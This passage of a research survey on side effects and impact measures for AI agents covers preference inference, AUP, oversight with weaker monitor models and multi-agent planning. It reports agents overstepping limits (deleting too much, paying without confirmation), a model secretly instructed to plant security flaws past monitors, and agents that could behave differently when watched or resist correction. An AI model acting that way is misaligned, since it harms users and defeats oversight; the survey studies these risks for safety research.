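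The robot has to know ψ and C beforehand, either from an expert or from earlier interactions with the user. Anand and Saisubramanian also treat ψ as constant, so the robot would not learn that someone answers readily in the morning but never while cooking. They assume that feedback, when given, is immediate and accurate. Saisubramanian had listed delayed and noisy feedback among the open problems in 2021. Delay matters most for permanent effects, because an objection to dirtying the carpet comes too late once the robot has crossed it.

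In the group's 2025 work on contextual priorities, Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian leave more of the decision to designers, who rank the objectives in advance.

### Preferences inferred from the starting state

Shah and colleagues have the robot infer what people want from the state of a room, which takes no effort from the user. This is possible because people have usually arranged the room to suit themselves before the robot arrives. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes chores as ways in which people want their house to be different, and adds that most of the ways it could be different are undesirable. A request identifies the change people want, and the robot can use the state of the house as evidence of what to leave alone.

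Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, considers many reward functions that Alice, the user, might have. For each one, it works out how likely Alice would have been to leave the room as the robot finds it. In outline, the probability of a reward function θ given the starting state s₀ is

P(θ | s₀) ∝ P(θ) · Σ P(τ | θ),

where the sum covers every possible history τ that ends in s₀. To calculate P(τ | θ), the algorithm assumes that Alice is more likely to take actions that serve her preferences well, but does not always do so. Rooms full of intact vases are much more likely if Alice dislikes breaking them.

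Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the idea to a carpet. If the carpet is still pristine after people have lived with it, they must have walked around it, so the robot should too. The paper treats the state of the room as another kind of human choice, alongside explicit feedback such as reward and punishment.

Each day the carpet stays clean gives the robot more evidence that the user minds a dirty carpet. Suppose people who don't mind cross it on half of all days and always leave marks, while those who do mind never cross it. The robot initially considers both kinds of user equally likely. After one clean day, the probability that the user minds is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67 percent. After five clean days, it is 1 / (1 + 0.5⁵), or about 97 percent.

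The robot therefore needs to know how long people have been using the room, what their actions do to it and how they choose those actions. If their shoes leave no marks, a clean carpet is no evidence that they care about it, even though the robot's wheels would ruin it. The state of the room is also evidence of what people wanted in the past, which may have changed. An owner who has decided to throw the carpet out tomorrow may have kept it as clean as an owner who wants to keep it.

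Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in simple environments, where the robot avoided side effects and also inferred some preferences that required it to act. Simulating every possible past is feasible in a gridworld but not in a real house. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues instead trained models to work backward from a state to the actions that probably produced it. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, their agent could reproduce a skill after seeing a single state. That state came from a policy that performed the skill optimally, so it reflected one objective much more clearly than a living room shared by several people would.

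### Can an impact measure do without human values?

Shah and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why doing nothing is an appealing baseline for impact penalties. A penalty that relies on this argument depends on human preferences even if nobody tells the agent what they are.

In the 2021 AXRP interview, Daniel Filan asked Krakovna whether an impact measure could work without any reference to what people want. He compared a butterfly whose flapping wings may change the weather all over the world a year later with a person who deliberately sends a hurricane into an important city. Filan suggested that the only difference between these cases might be that people care about one much more than the other.

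Krakovna doubted that such a measure could be useful, a point she credited to Rohin Shah. She also mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but it may matter if the water is special in some way. She was not sure how much she liked the example, but she accepted its conclusion.

Krakovna said that information about preferences could enter an impact measure in at least two places: the features used to describe the world, and the weights given to the options that the agent should preserve. One objection is that an agent that has to learn human preferences anyway might as well learn all of them and do without a separate measure. Krakovna was uncertain about this, but thought that a separate term for low impact might still make the reward function easier for people to interpret. That is a smaller benefit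 than sparing designers the need to specify values.

Saisubramanian and colleagues similarly object, from the planning side, that a penalty on all deviations may also apply to effects that people would welcome. Lindner and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on impact regularizers, give an example in which the penalty can lead to the more harmful choice. An AI controls a chemical plant and earns reward for its rate of production, minus a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions produce the same amount, but one releases a ton of toxic waste and the other three tons of oxygen. The AI chooses the toxic reaction at any positive penalty weight, unless the weight is so high that it shuts down the plant. It would also have no reason to remove carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

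The usual deviation measures can accommodate values to some extent. Lindner and colleagues write them in the general form

d(s, s′) = Σ wₓ f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s)),

where s is the current state and s′ the baseline. Each Vₓ gives the value of a state for some goal, wₓ is the weight of that goal, and f determines whether losses, gains or both count. A designer could include a goal that toxic waste would frustrate and give it a large weight. But choosing goals and weights that work in every state is again a problem of specifying what people want, and the designer can again leave something out.

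Lindner and colleagues identify other problems that would remain even if designers got the values right:

- **Undoing earlier effects.** To stop an agent from undoing the benefits of its task, Krakovna and colleagues had proposed rewarding every state in which the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues reply that this reward could outweigh later side effects, that many tasks have no clear point of completion, and that the agent would gain a reason to resist being shut down. They suggest using a causal graph to separate the consequences of reaching the goal from everything else, which the agent would be free to undo.
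- **Chaotic environments.** If small actions change a great deal, the penalty applies to almost everything the agent does. The agent then either does nothing or has so low a penalty that it may cause real harm. One possible remedy is to compare probabilities of outcomes, averaged over outside disturbances, instead of two specific courses of events.
- **Delayed effects.** Simulations that have the agent do nothing after its current action misjudge plans that need several steps. An agent that considers jumping, for instance, cannot include its preparations for landing. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

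### Keeping options open until the objective is known

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli treat the missing values as information that will arrive later. They describe a game between a human, who knows the true reward function, and an agent, which has only a probability for each possible reward function. At a random time t, the human reveals the whole function, and the agent then follows the best policy for it. The problem is to decide how the agent should act before t.

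They prove that the expected value of a policy, suitably normalized, is

(1 − γ) E[Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ Power(sₜ)],

where the sum runs from step 0 to step t and γ is the discount factor. R̄ is the average of the possible reward functions. Power(s) is the average value that the agent could attain from state s onward if it knew which reward function was correct. The agent therefore has to balance what it expects to earn now against its ability to do whatever the human turns out to want.

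If the human has the same probability p of revealing the reward at every step, the agent can solve this as an ordinary MDP with the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) R̄(s) + p E[V*(s)]

and a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. V*(s) is the best value attainable from s under the true reward function, averaged here over the possibilities. When an explanation is likely to come soon, the agent puts more weight on keeping its options open. When it may never come, the agent can do no better than maximize the average reward. Krakovna and colleagues' future-task reward is approximately a special case, in which every possible objective is to reach one particular state and all states are equally likely.

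Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli used this criterion to grade AUP in two of the earlier gridworlds, revealing the true objective after 10 of 20 steps. In one test, the true objective gave 1 point for being at the goal and −2 for causing the side effect. AUP scored 472 points more than an ordinary agent in Options, the gridworld with the crate, and 495 more in Damage, the one with the pacing person. When the researchers reversed the signs of this objective, AUP scored only 2 points less than the ordinary agent in Options and 20 less in Damage. An agent that had avoided the side effect could therefore still cause it later if people wanted it.

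AUP performed less consistently on 1,000 random objectives. It beat the ordinary agent on 78 percent of them in Options but only 49 percent in Damage, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They had drawn the objectives from the same distribution as AUP's auxiliary goals, which should have made the test relatively favorable to AUP. The researchers also did not derive AUP as a solution to their game. The theorem supports keeping options open but does not show which penalty does this best.

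The carpet example shows how close the game is to the planners' setting. Suppose D is equally likely to be 0 or 20. Without more information, the short route has an average total cost of 2 + 10 = 12, so the robot takes the long route at a cost of 6. If it knew D, it would take the short route when D is 0 and the long one when D is 20, at an average cost of 4, so knowing D is worth 2. A robot that can ask the user should ask if the interruption costs the user less than 2. The robot in the game cannot ask, but it can stand still until the user explains. If each step of waiting costs c, the average wait costs c/p, and waiting is worthwhile only if c/p is less than 2.

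In both settings, a person supplies the missing value, and until then the agent tries to avoid actions that could turn out to be bad. But the human in the game reveals everything at once, accurately and without effort, at a time the agent cannot influence. This leaves out the problems that planners have studied most, namely which question to ask and how much effort the answer is worth. It also assumes that the agent cannot stop people from correcting it. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli acknowledge that, outside the game, an agent might do so to preserve its own options.

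The agent in the game also needs probabilities for the possible reward functions, which the researchers admit are hard to specify. Suppose the robot believes D has only a 10 percent chance of being 20 and is otherwise 0. The average total cost of the short route is then 2 + 2 = 4, so the robot prefers it to the detour. If the cost of waiting is too high, it crosses immediately and ruins an heirloom one time in ten. Zhang and colleagues' robot would never cross without permission, however small the chance of damage.

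Lindner and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, using a high impact penalty to prompt the agent to ask its designer for feedback, rather than to reduce its reward directly. In the carpet example, relative reachability would flag the short route, and the user could then tell the robot whether the carpet is an heirloom or rubbish. Nobody would have to find a penalty weight that suits both cases.

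Someone would still have to decide how high the penalty must be before the agent asks. In a chaotic environment, the agent might ask about almost every action. In the chemical plant, an agent with a penalty based on mass would be more likely to ask about three tons of oxygen than about a ton of toxic waste.

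## How capable the agent is and how serious the harm

Most planning papers are about agents such as household robots and cars, whose side effects matter but do not justify taking them out of service. If a robot dirties a carpet, its user is annoyed and perhaps poorer, but can still correct the robot. Alignment researchers test their methods in equally simple worlds, but they often have in mind a future system that could do so much damage that nobody could correct it afterward. They therefore want to know whether a method would prevent the worst outcome, while planning researchers want to know whether it reduces common harms with acceptable trade-offs.

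### Do tests catch the severe failures?

Planning researchers justify working on moderate harms by arguing that developers test for catastrophic failures before release. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that moderate harms are more common and that developers often overlook them, especially when the only remedy is to withdraw the product. Their example of a safety-critical failure is a self-driving car that does not recognize a construction worker's hand signals.

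They acknowledge that their own task-first method does not suit failures of that kind. With a slack of 3, the carpet robot takes the short route whether D is 5 or 5 million. In their overview, they also rate ten methods, including relative reachability and AUP, and conclude that these generally suit harms that are significant but not safety-critical. This conclusion is awkward because alignment researchers developed these methods partly out of concern about catastrophes.

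The claim that developers catch severe failures is easier to defend for cars than for general-purpose agents. In 2026, a developer was testing agents' cybersecurity skills when the agents broke into another company's systems, so the tests themselves exposed outsiders to a severe failure.

Ordinary tests can also miss failures that depend on how a user words a request. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, searched for such failures in computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen as a person would. One harmless task was to create a remote-login account with limited access. After a small change to the request, the agent turned on password login for the whole machine, which made the machine easier to attack.

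Their system, AutoElicit, starts with a task from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. A language model proposes a plausible harm and slightly rewords the request to make that harm more likely. Other models check that the request still sounds realistic, has a safe interpretation and does not ask for the harm. If the agent then does nothing harmful, AutoElicit revises the wording and tries again, up to ten times. Jones and colleagues counted only harmful steps that the agent took on purpose after misreading what the user wanted, not slips such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save".

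The table gives the share of starting rewordings that led to harm and the share that led to harm that an AI judge rated high or critical.

| Agent | Operating-system tasks: any harm | High or critical | Tasks across several apps: any harm | High or critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 10.1% | 60.8% | 9.3% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 13.2% | 67.8% | 8.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% | 15.0% | 86.7% | 15.3% |

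These figures come from a deliberate search for failures, so they do not measure how often agents cause harm in normal use. The judge also made mistakes. Researchers confirmed 79.5 percent of the "harmful" verdicts they checked and 98 percent of the "harmless" ones. Opus was tested on fewer tasks, which were selected differently, so the table does not establish that it is more dangerous than Haiku.

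The severity ratings partly support the planners, since most of the harms were rated low or medium, as Saisubramanian and colleagues conjectured. The results give weaker support for testing. For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. Every operating-system task, and more than 80 percent of the tasks that spanned several apps, still led to harm under some rewording.

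More capable agents also caused harm. When Jones and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the cases that had produced Haiku's most severe harms, people confirmed harm in up to 60 percent of the operating-system cases and 80 percent of the others. The researchers also tried 117 confirmed rewordings on seven other agents, running each three times. Depending on the agent, between 35 and 54 percent of the rewordings caused harm at least once. The two agents with the lowest rates, both from the EvoCUA family, were about as good at OSWorld tasks as Operator and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, or better. Harm was common when a vague request to clean something up led the agent to delete too much.

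### Designing for the worst outcome

Alignment researchers start from the possibility that testing misses a severe failure. In a grant application included in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) recommendations, Alex Turner said he wanted an equation for impact under which "an impact-limited paperclip maximizer would only make a few thousand paperclips". The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which would turn everything it could reach into them. Its objective is badly wrong and its designer has not noticed. A good impact measure would limit the harm from that mistake to a small amount of wasted material.

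A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a fleet of robots causes a million minor accidents a year, each doing 1 unit of harm. A catastrophe that does 10 billion units of harm adds the same expected harm if its probability is 1 in 10,000 a year. If testing makes the catastrophe far less likely than that, developers can do more good by preventing minor accidents. If testing cannot show that the probability is that low, they have reason to design for the catastrophe first. The calculation leaves out another reason to do so, which is that people may not get the chance to learn from a catastrophe as they can from minor accidents.

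### When the agent can anticipate correction

A method that works for a household robot may fail for a more capable agent. The slack, for example, limits the agent's loss relative to its best plan, and a more capable agent may have a better plan available. In the carpet example, the short route costs 2 and the detour costs 6, so a slack of 4 permits the detour. If an improved robot can cross the carpet at a cost of 1, the detour loses 5, which is more than the slack allows, so the robot dirties the carpet. If it also finds a clean route with a cost of 4, that route loses only 3, so the robot can take it and keep the carpet clean.

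Learning from feedback has a different weakness. In the planning experiments, the agent's model of the world does not include the person who corrects it, so the agent cannot plan around the corrections. A more capable agent might foresee that each correction will make it give up part of its task. Since its task comes first, it would have a reason to take the long route when its user is watching and the short one otherwise.

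Locked features offer better protection, because no gain on the task can justify changing one. But the agent benefits whenever its user unlocks a feature, so an agent that could choose how to word its questions would have a reason to make them persuasive. AUP directly addresses part of this problem by penalizing gains in ability as well as losses, which is why Turner and colleagues' gridworld agent left its off switch alone.

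Training can also make an agent less careful even if it never tries to avoid correction. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trained small language models to work as office assistants and to ask before doing anything irreversible. They labeled each of the assistant's 18 tools by its effect:

- Pure tools only calculate something.
- Read tools look at data without changing it.
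- Write tools make changes that someone can correct later.
- Destructive tools delete data, reach other people or move money.

Sending an email is labeled destructive because the recipient cannot unread it. Under its instructions, the model must get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action, read data before changing it, and never repeat an action that creates, sends or pays. By default, the model does not see the labels. A program replays each run and uses the labels to check whether the model followed the rules.

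The main model, Qwen3-4B, initially took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks. Training on correct examples eliminated these actions and raised its success rate from 53 to 99 percent. Kovalenko and Redchych then tested the models in an online shop, with 547 tasks and 17 tools that had not appeared in training.

| Model | Shop tasks completed, before and after training | Unconfirmed destructive actions, before and after training |
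|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74%, 83% | 7, 24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13%, 54% | 1, 45 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14%, 40% | 2, 6 |
| Falcon3-3B | 8%, 35% | 2, 39 |

The three weaker models completed few tasks before training, so their low initial counts may reflect inability rather than caution. Qwen3-4B is better evidence, because it could already use the shop and usually asked before paying. Training made it more capable but less careful. On 28 tasks that involved a purchase, its trained versions paid without asking 13 to 19 times.

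Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the models had learned to associate asking for confirmation with the names of the office tools rather than with irreversible effects. Adding the effect labels to the tool descriptions and varying the tools' names during training reduced Qwen3-4B's unconfirmed actions from 24 to 19, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Training it to decline requests that its tools could not fulfill raised the number to 64. A training method that contrasts good actions with bad ones reduced it to 5, but the model's task completion rate was 16.6 percentage points lower than that of a comparable model trained only on good examples.

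Falcon3-3B became perfectly safe in the shop after a different kind of training in declining requests, but only because it almost stopped using its tools. An impact penalty with too high a weight likewise makes an agent safe by making it do almost nothing.

These models have at most 4 billion parameters, so larger ones might learn the general rule. The simulated user also approved every proposal it recognized, even a mistaken one, so the tests do not measure how much harm a careful user could have prevented by refusing. None of these models is nearly as capable as the AI in alignment thought experiments, but each could spend a customer's money without permission, because the harm an agent can do depends on its access as well as its intelligence.

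### Doubts among alignment researchers

Some alignment researchers doubt that impact measures would help with the systems that motivated work on them. Oliver Habryka expressed this doubt when recommending that the Long-Term Future Fund give Turner $30,000. Habryka supported the grant because he admired how Turner had studied the field, proposed ideas early and sought criticism, but he thought work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of alignment. He reported that various other researchers agreed.

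However, Habryka had not studied the area closely enough to put much weight on this view, and mostly deferred to trusted researchers who were excited about Turner's work. Without their support, Habryka would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large, and would have worried that it might draw attention away from more promising approaches.

Turner responded by asking on the forum LessWrong for the *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. Turner thought the problem might be too hard to solve, or that a solution might not be very useful.

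In her reply, Victoria Krakovna worried most that an impact measure in the real world would mostly respond to things nobody cares about. An AUP agent with random auxiliary goals might protect particular arrangements of air molecules. An agent that could not perceive molecules would avoid this mistake, but it might fail to notice a poisonous gas in the room.

Krakovna's next concern was the unpredictable consequences of ordinary actions, such as which children are eventually born because someone took a different route to work. A penalty that counted these consequences would rule out every action, but one that ignored them might give the agent a reason to cause them deliberately. The easiest solution Krakovna could see was to limit how well the agent predicts the effects of its actions, which would also make it less useful. This is a serious problem for capable agents, because their capability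 depends largely on good prediction.

Krakovna argued that an impact measure can still be useful if it depends on human values, as long as it is easier to design than a complete account of them. She suggested that Shah and colleagues' algorithm, which infers from the state of a room what to leave alone, may already meet this standard. She proposed testing impact measures in more complex environments, such as Atari games. The later SafeLife experiments were a step in this direction, although they too took place in a game.

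Wei Dai pointed out in the same discussion that researchers often fail to say how safe they want a system to be. AUP seemed to aim only at avoiding catastrophic side effects. An AI that avoids only catastrophes could still cause serious lesser harms, so people could not use it for ordinary purposes such as inventing a better product. They would have to reserve it for reducing the risk of human extinction or similar disasters, where lesser harms might be worth accepting. On this view, an impact measure could meet alignment standards and still fail the planners' standards.

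Another reply quoted Rohin Shah, who thought it would be hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and leave the AI useful all at once. Shah expected a strong tradeoff between usefulness and the other two aims, a problem researchers had not yet addressed. The forum user Vaniver expected impact measures to be part of a solution to alignment but doubted that working on them separately would bring that solution closer. Vaniver had still learned from relative reachability how much human judgment goes into describing the world before anyone can measure a change in it.

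Paul Christiano questioned whether a solution would be useful, because he thought a catastrophe was unlikely to come from an AI that people wanted to have a small impact. He thought it more likely that AI would make the world change faster and faster until people no longer understood or controlled what was happening. They would then want AI to help negotiate agreements and improve institutions, which would itself have a large impact. Turner added that competition would be a problem even if low-impact agents worked, because one developer who set the penalty too low or abandoned it could undo everyone else's caution.

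Turner later also became pessimistic about using impact measures for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. Turner still thought they could help in small deployments, where a robot that makes a mistake might drive to the wrong part of a warehouse instead of smashing furniture. Turner also thought the research was worthwhile, partly because it could help explain why agents seek power. The remaining practical use is close to what planners have in mind, which is agents whose mistakes people can survive and correct.

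### An impact penalty that adjusts itself

Overman and Bayati designed their adaptation of AUP for language-model agents that may be more capable than their overseers. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, a strong model proposes several actions and gives each a utility U(s, a). Weaker models, the overseers, also score each action. The penalty for an action is how much these scores differ from the scores for a cautious baseline action a₀, such as deferring to a person:

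Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. This resembles AUP's penalty, but the overseers' scores replace the values of auxiliary goals, which would be very hard to calculate for a language-model agent. The agent takes the action with the highest U(s, a) − λₜΔ(s, a).

Nobody has to choose the right weight λ in advance. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weight:

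λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

α is the average loss the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, an action with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.285, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore reverse the increase from one harmful action.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss after T actions is at most

α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/T,

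where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline. The second term shrinks toward zero as T grows. The proof requires a harmless baseline and overseers who can tell every other action apart from it. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen.

The main test used 300 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes, with low, medium and high effort, and the low-effort fix was the baseline. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the high-effort fix. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed every fix, but each copy saw only four random files from the project.

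| Rule for choosing a fix | Chosen fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always low effort | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target α = 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always high effort | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rates of planted flaws stayed close to the targets or below them, but they are weak evidence of how well the overseers spotted flaws. Even with poor overseers, the adjustment rule pushes the rate toward the target by making the agent choose the baseline more often. This reduces the number of problems the agent solves. At a target of 5 percent, it solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than it would have with low effort alone. The medium-effort fixes never contained a planted flaw, so a rule of always choosing them would have been a useful comparison.

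An earlier version of the experiment showed the same tradeoff. With a target of 5 percent, the system blocked 79 percent of attempts to insert a flaw but deferred on about two thirds of all problems.

Overman and Bayati also tested the method in text adventures that label unethical choices. In one game, with a target of 10 percent, avoidable violations fell from 30 to 8.2 percent, and the agent kept 76 percent of its reward. In another, violations fell from 21.5 to 10.9 percent and the reward hardly changed.

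The adjustable weight was most useful when the danger changed. In one test, the probability of a secret instruction to plant a flaw suddenly rose from 20 to 80 percent. The target rate of flawed fixes was 5 percent. During the dangerous period, the actual rate was 6.1 percent with the adjustable weight and 18.2 percent with a system in which the overseers voted and the approval threshold adapted.

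A direct comparison with AUP was less decisive. It used a gridworld where animals were common in summer and rare in winter. The new method did less harm than fixed-weight AUP in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 33). The new agent also spent less time standing still and, in winter, explored more of the grid.

All of this depends on learning the true loss after each action. In the software test, the researchers knew which fixes contained a flaw because they had arranged for the flaws to be there. In real use, a hidden flaw might go unnoticed for years. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in the reported losses average out over time, but errors that always favor the agent may not. If the reported loss can be too low by as much as 0.2, a target of 0.05 guarantees only that the true loss will average at most 0.25 in the long run. An agent that could hide its mistakes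 would therefore weaken the guarantee.

The method also limits how often harm occurs but not how severe it is. Each loss is at most 1, so a catastrophe can raise the weight no more than any other harm with a loss of 1, and only after it has happened. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and regard it as a complement to monitoring individual actions.

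## Side effects on other agents

Relative reachability, AUP and future-task rewards all protect what the agent itself can still do. In their 2022 planning paper, Klassen and colleagues give an example of what this misses. A tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf can still use it later, but shorter agents may not be able to reach it. A robot that keeps a screwdriver after finishing a job makes its own next job easier but everyone else's harder. In 2019, Turner had informally discussed counting other agents' abilities. Klassen and colleagues defined the idea precisely and built planners that use it.

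### Blocked goals and broken plans

The setting is a shared environment in which each agent has its own set of actions. The acting agent carries out its plan, and then some agent, possibly the same one, gets a turn. Klassen and colleagues compare this to roommates who each cook dinner alone in the same kitchen. The acting agent only tries to leave the environment usable, without negotiating with the others or expecting them to cooperate.

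They distinguish three kinds of side effect:

- A fluent side effect is any change in a fluent that the goal did not ask for, which is the broad definition of a side effect in STRIPS terms.
- A goal side effect occurs when another agent could have achieved some goal before the plan but cannot achieve it afterward.
- A policy side effect occurs when another agent's particular way of achieving a goal no longer works, even if a different way would.

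Policy side effects matter because making a new plan takes effort. A goal side effect breaks every policy that would have achieved the goal, but a plan can break a policy while leaving the goal achievable.

To compare plans, someone has to supply a set H of pairs, each consisting of a goal Ĝ and an agent i that might pursue it, with a weight w for each pair. The score of a plan π is

Σ w(Ĝ, i) · I(agent i cannot achieve Ĝ after π),

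where I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A goal-preserving plan has the lowest possible score. The score for policy side effects has the same form, with a policy in place of the agent. If each weight is the probability that the next agent to act will have that goal, the plan with the lowest score is the one least likely to block whoever comes next. The weights can also express how important it is to keep a goal available, even if nobody is likely to choose it.

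In the main example, the Canadian wildlife domain, a robot truck has to cross a grid to reach a factory. It leaves oil on every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, the oil cuts the animals off from all three places, so with weights of 1 the plan scores 3.

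The truck can also clean up to three cells. If it cleans the right ones on its way, the beaver can still get to the tree and the raccoon to the fountain, and the score falls to 1. However, the raccoon has to change its planned route. This plan has two policy side effects, one for the raccoon's route and one for the beaver's route to the wood.

### Turning side effects into costs

Existing planners can take a problem whose actions have costs and find the plan with the lowest total cost. Klassen and colleagues use these planners by compiling each problem, which means rewriting it so that only side effects add to a plan's cost.

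One way to minimize fluent side effects is to add an "end" action that the planner can take only once it has achieved the goal. The planner must then check off every fluent outside the goal, with a penalty of 1 for each fluent whose value differs from its value at the start. The complete plan with the lowest total penalty is the one that changes the fewest of these fluents.

For policy side effects, the planner needs a test of whether another agent's plan still works. Klassen and colleagues use regression, which works backward from a goal. If the facts in φ must be true after action a, then the facts that must be true before it are

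(φ \ Add(a)) ∪ Pre(a),

where Pre(a) is the set of preconditions of a. This holds only if a deletes nothing in φ. Applying the rule to the last action of the beaver's plan, then to the last two, and so on, gives a series of conditions. If any of them is true when the truck has finished, the beaver can complete its plan from that point, and checking it off is free. Otherwise the planner pays the weight of that policy.

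Goal side effects take the most work to handle because any plan that achieves an animal's goal will do, so the planner has to solve the animals' planning problems as well as the truck's. When the truck reaches the factory, a "clone" action stores a copy of the whole state. The planner then searches for a way for each animal to reach its goal, resetting the world to the stored copy between attempts. If it gives up on a goal, it incurs a penalty equal to that goal's weight.

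*Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* proves that these rewritten problems give the right answers. A plan for the goal-preserving version can have a higher cost than its side effects warrant, for instance if the planner incurs the cost of skipping a goal that the beaver could have reached. The lowest-cost plan never does this, so its cost equals the lowest possible score.

Because ordinary actions have zero cost in the rewritten problems, these planners accept any amount of extra work to avoid a side effect. In the carpet example, if another member of the household may want a clean carpet, the robot takes the detour whether its original cost is 6 or 600, whereas a planner that put the task first would allow only limited slack. If no goal on the list requires a clean carpet, a goal-preserving planner has no reason to take the detour. Klassen and colleagues suggest that later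 definitions could take action costs into account.

### Results and limits of the planning method

Besides the wildlife problem, the researchers tested 11 problems adapted from planning competitions. In Zenotravel, aircraft carry passengers. In Floortile, robots paint floor tiles and cannot stand on a painted tile. In Storage, hoists move crates. The researchers made each aircraft, robot or hoist a separate agent. The table shows six of the 12 problems.

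| Problem | Goals blocked: ordinary plan | Goals blocked: fewest changes | Goals blocked: goal-preserving plan | Policies broken: ordinary plan | Policies broken: policy-preserving plan | Planning time: ordinary and goal-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 s, 38.0 s |
| Zenotravel B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 s, 24.6 s |
| Floortile A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 s, 56.4 s |
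| Floortile C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 s, 97.2 s |
| Storage C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.4 s, 16.2 s |
| Storage C with three times the objects | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.4 s, 53.7 s |

The number of changes a plan made was an unreliable guide to harm. In the wildlife problem, the plan with the fewest changes altered 13 fluents instead of 17 but still blocked all three goals. In Floortile A, the plan with the fewest changes blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable.

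There is little evidence for goal-preserving plans, because the ordinary plan blocked no goals in seven of the 12 problems. Three of the other five are the same storage problem with different numbers of irrelevant objects. Policy-preserving plans had more room to improve on ordinary plans, and broke fewer policies in eight problems and the same number in four.

Planning time for the wildlife problem rose from 0.5 seconds to 38 seconds in the goal-preserving version, though some of the increase may come from the different planner that version needed. Finding a policy-preserving plan took only 6.5 seconds. That plan broke one policy. Blocking a goal always breaks the policy for it, so the plan blocked at most one of the three goals and did as well for the animals as the slower method.

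Compiling a problem also takes time. For Storage C, compilation time rose from about 1 second to about 50 when the researchers tripled the number of objects by adding irrelevant ones. Their program writes out every action for every combination of objects, and they expect that a better program could avoid much of this work.

Klassen and colleagues describe their treatment as somewhat myopic because it considers only what other agents can do immediately after the plan, not the longer sequences of goals that may follow. It also assumes that nobody else acts during the plan, and like the other methods, it depends on the model's vocabulary. A robot that protects the goals on its list may still disrupt unlisted ones. The same technique could help someone find a plan that deliberately restricts what others can do.

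### Considerate reinforcement learning

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. The setting is again a shared kitchen, where others act after the agent has finished. The others follow fixed policies instead of learning, because the researchers assume that a robot cannot make people cooperate consistently.

Until it finishes, the agent receives α₁r₁(s, a, s′), where r₁ is its task reward. When it reaches a final state s′, it receives

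α₁r₁(s, a, s′) + γα₂F(s′),

where F(s′) estimates how well others can do from that state. The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". With α₂ = 0, the agent ignores everyone else, and with α₁ = 0, it ignores its own task reward.

The agent does not have to know who will come next. It has a set of value functions V that the next agent might have, each with a probability P(V). Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues define F in three ways:

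- The expected value, Σ P(V)V(s′).
- The worst case, which is the lowest V(s′) among the value functions with a probability above zero.
- The expected value without credit for improvements, Σ P(V) min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state.

The choice can determine whether the carpet robot takes the detour. Suppose again that D has a 10 percent chance of being 20 and is otherwise 0, with both coefficients at 1 and no discounting. A robot that uses the expected value still crosses the carpet. A robot that uses the worst case takes the detour, because crossing has a total cost of 2 + 20 = 22 and the detour has a cost of 6. If D could be at most 3, the robot would cross under either definition.

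In one test, six agents with separate entrances all want to play with a doll, and the first to play decides where to leave it. Its choice depends on how it takes the others into account. If it considers their expected value, it leaves the doll near the majority of them. If it considers the worst case among them, it puts the doll as close as possible to the agent farthest from it. If it gets no credit for making others better off, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of them. An agent that considers only its own future leaves the doll by its own door.

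### Kitchens, keys and gardens

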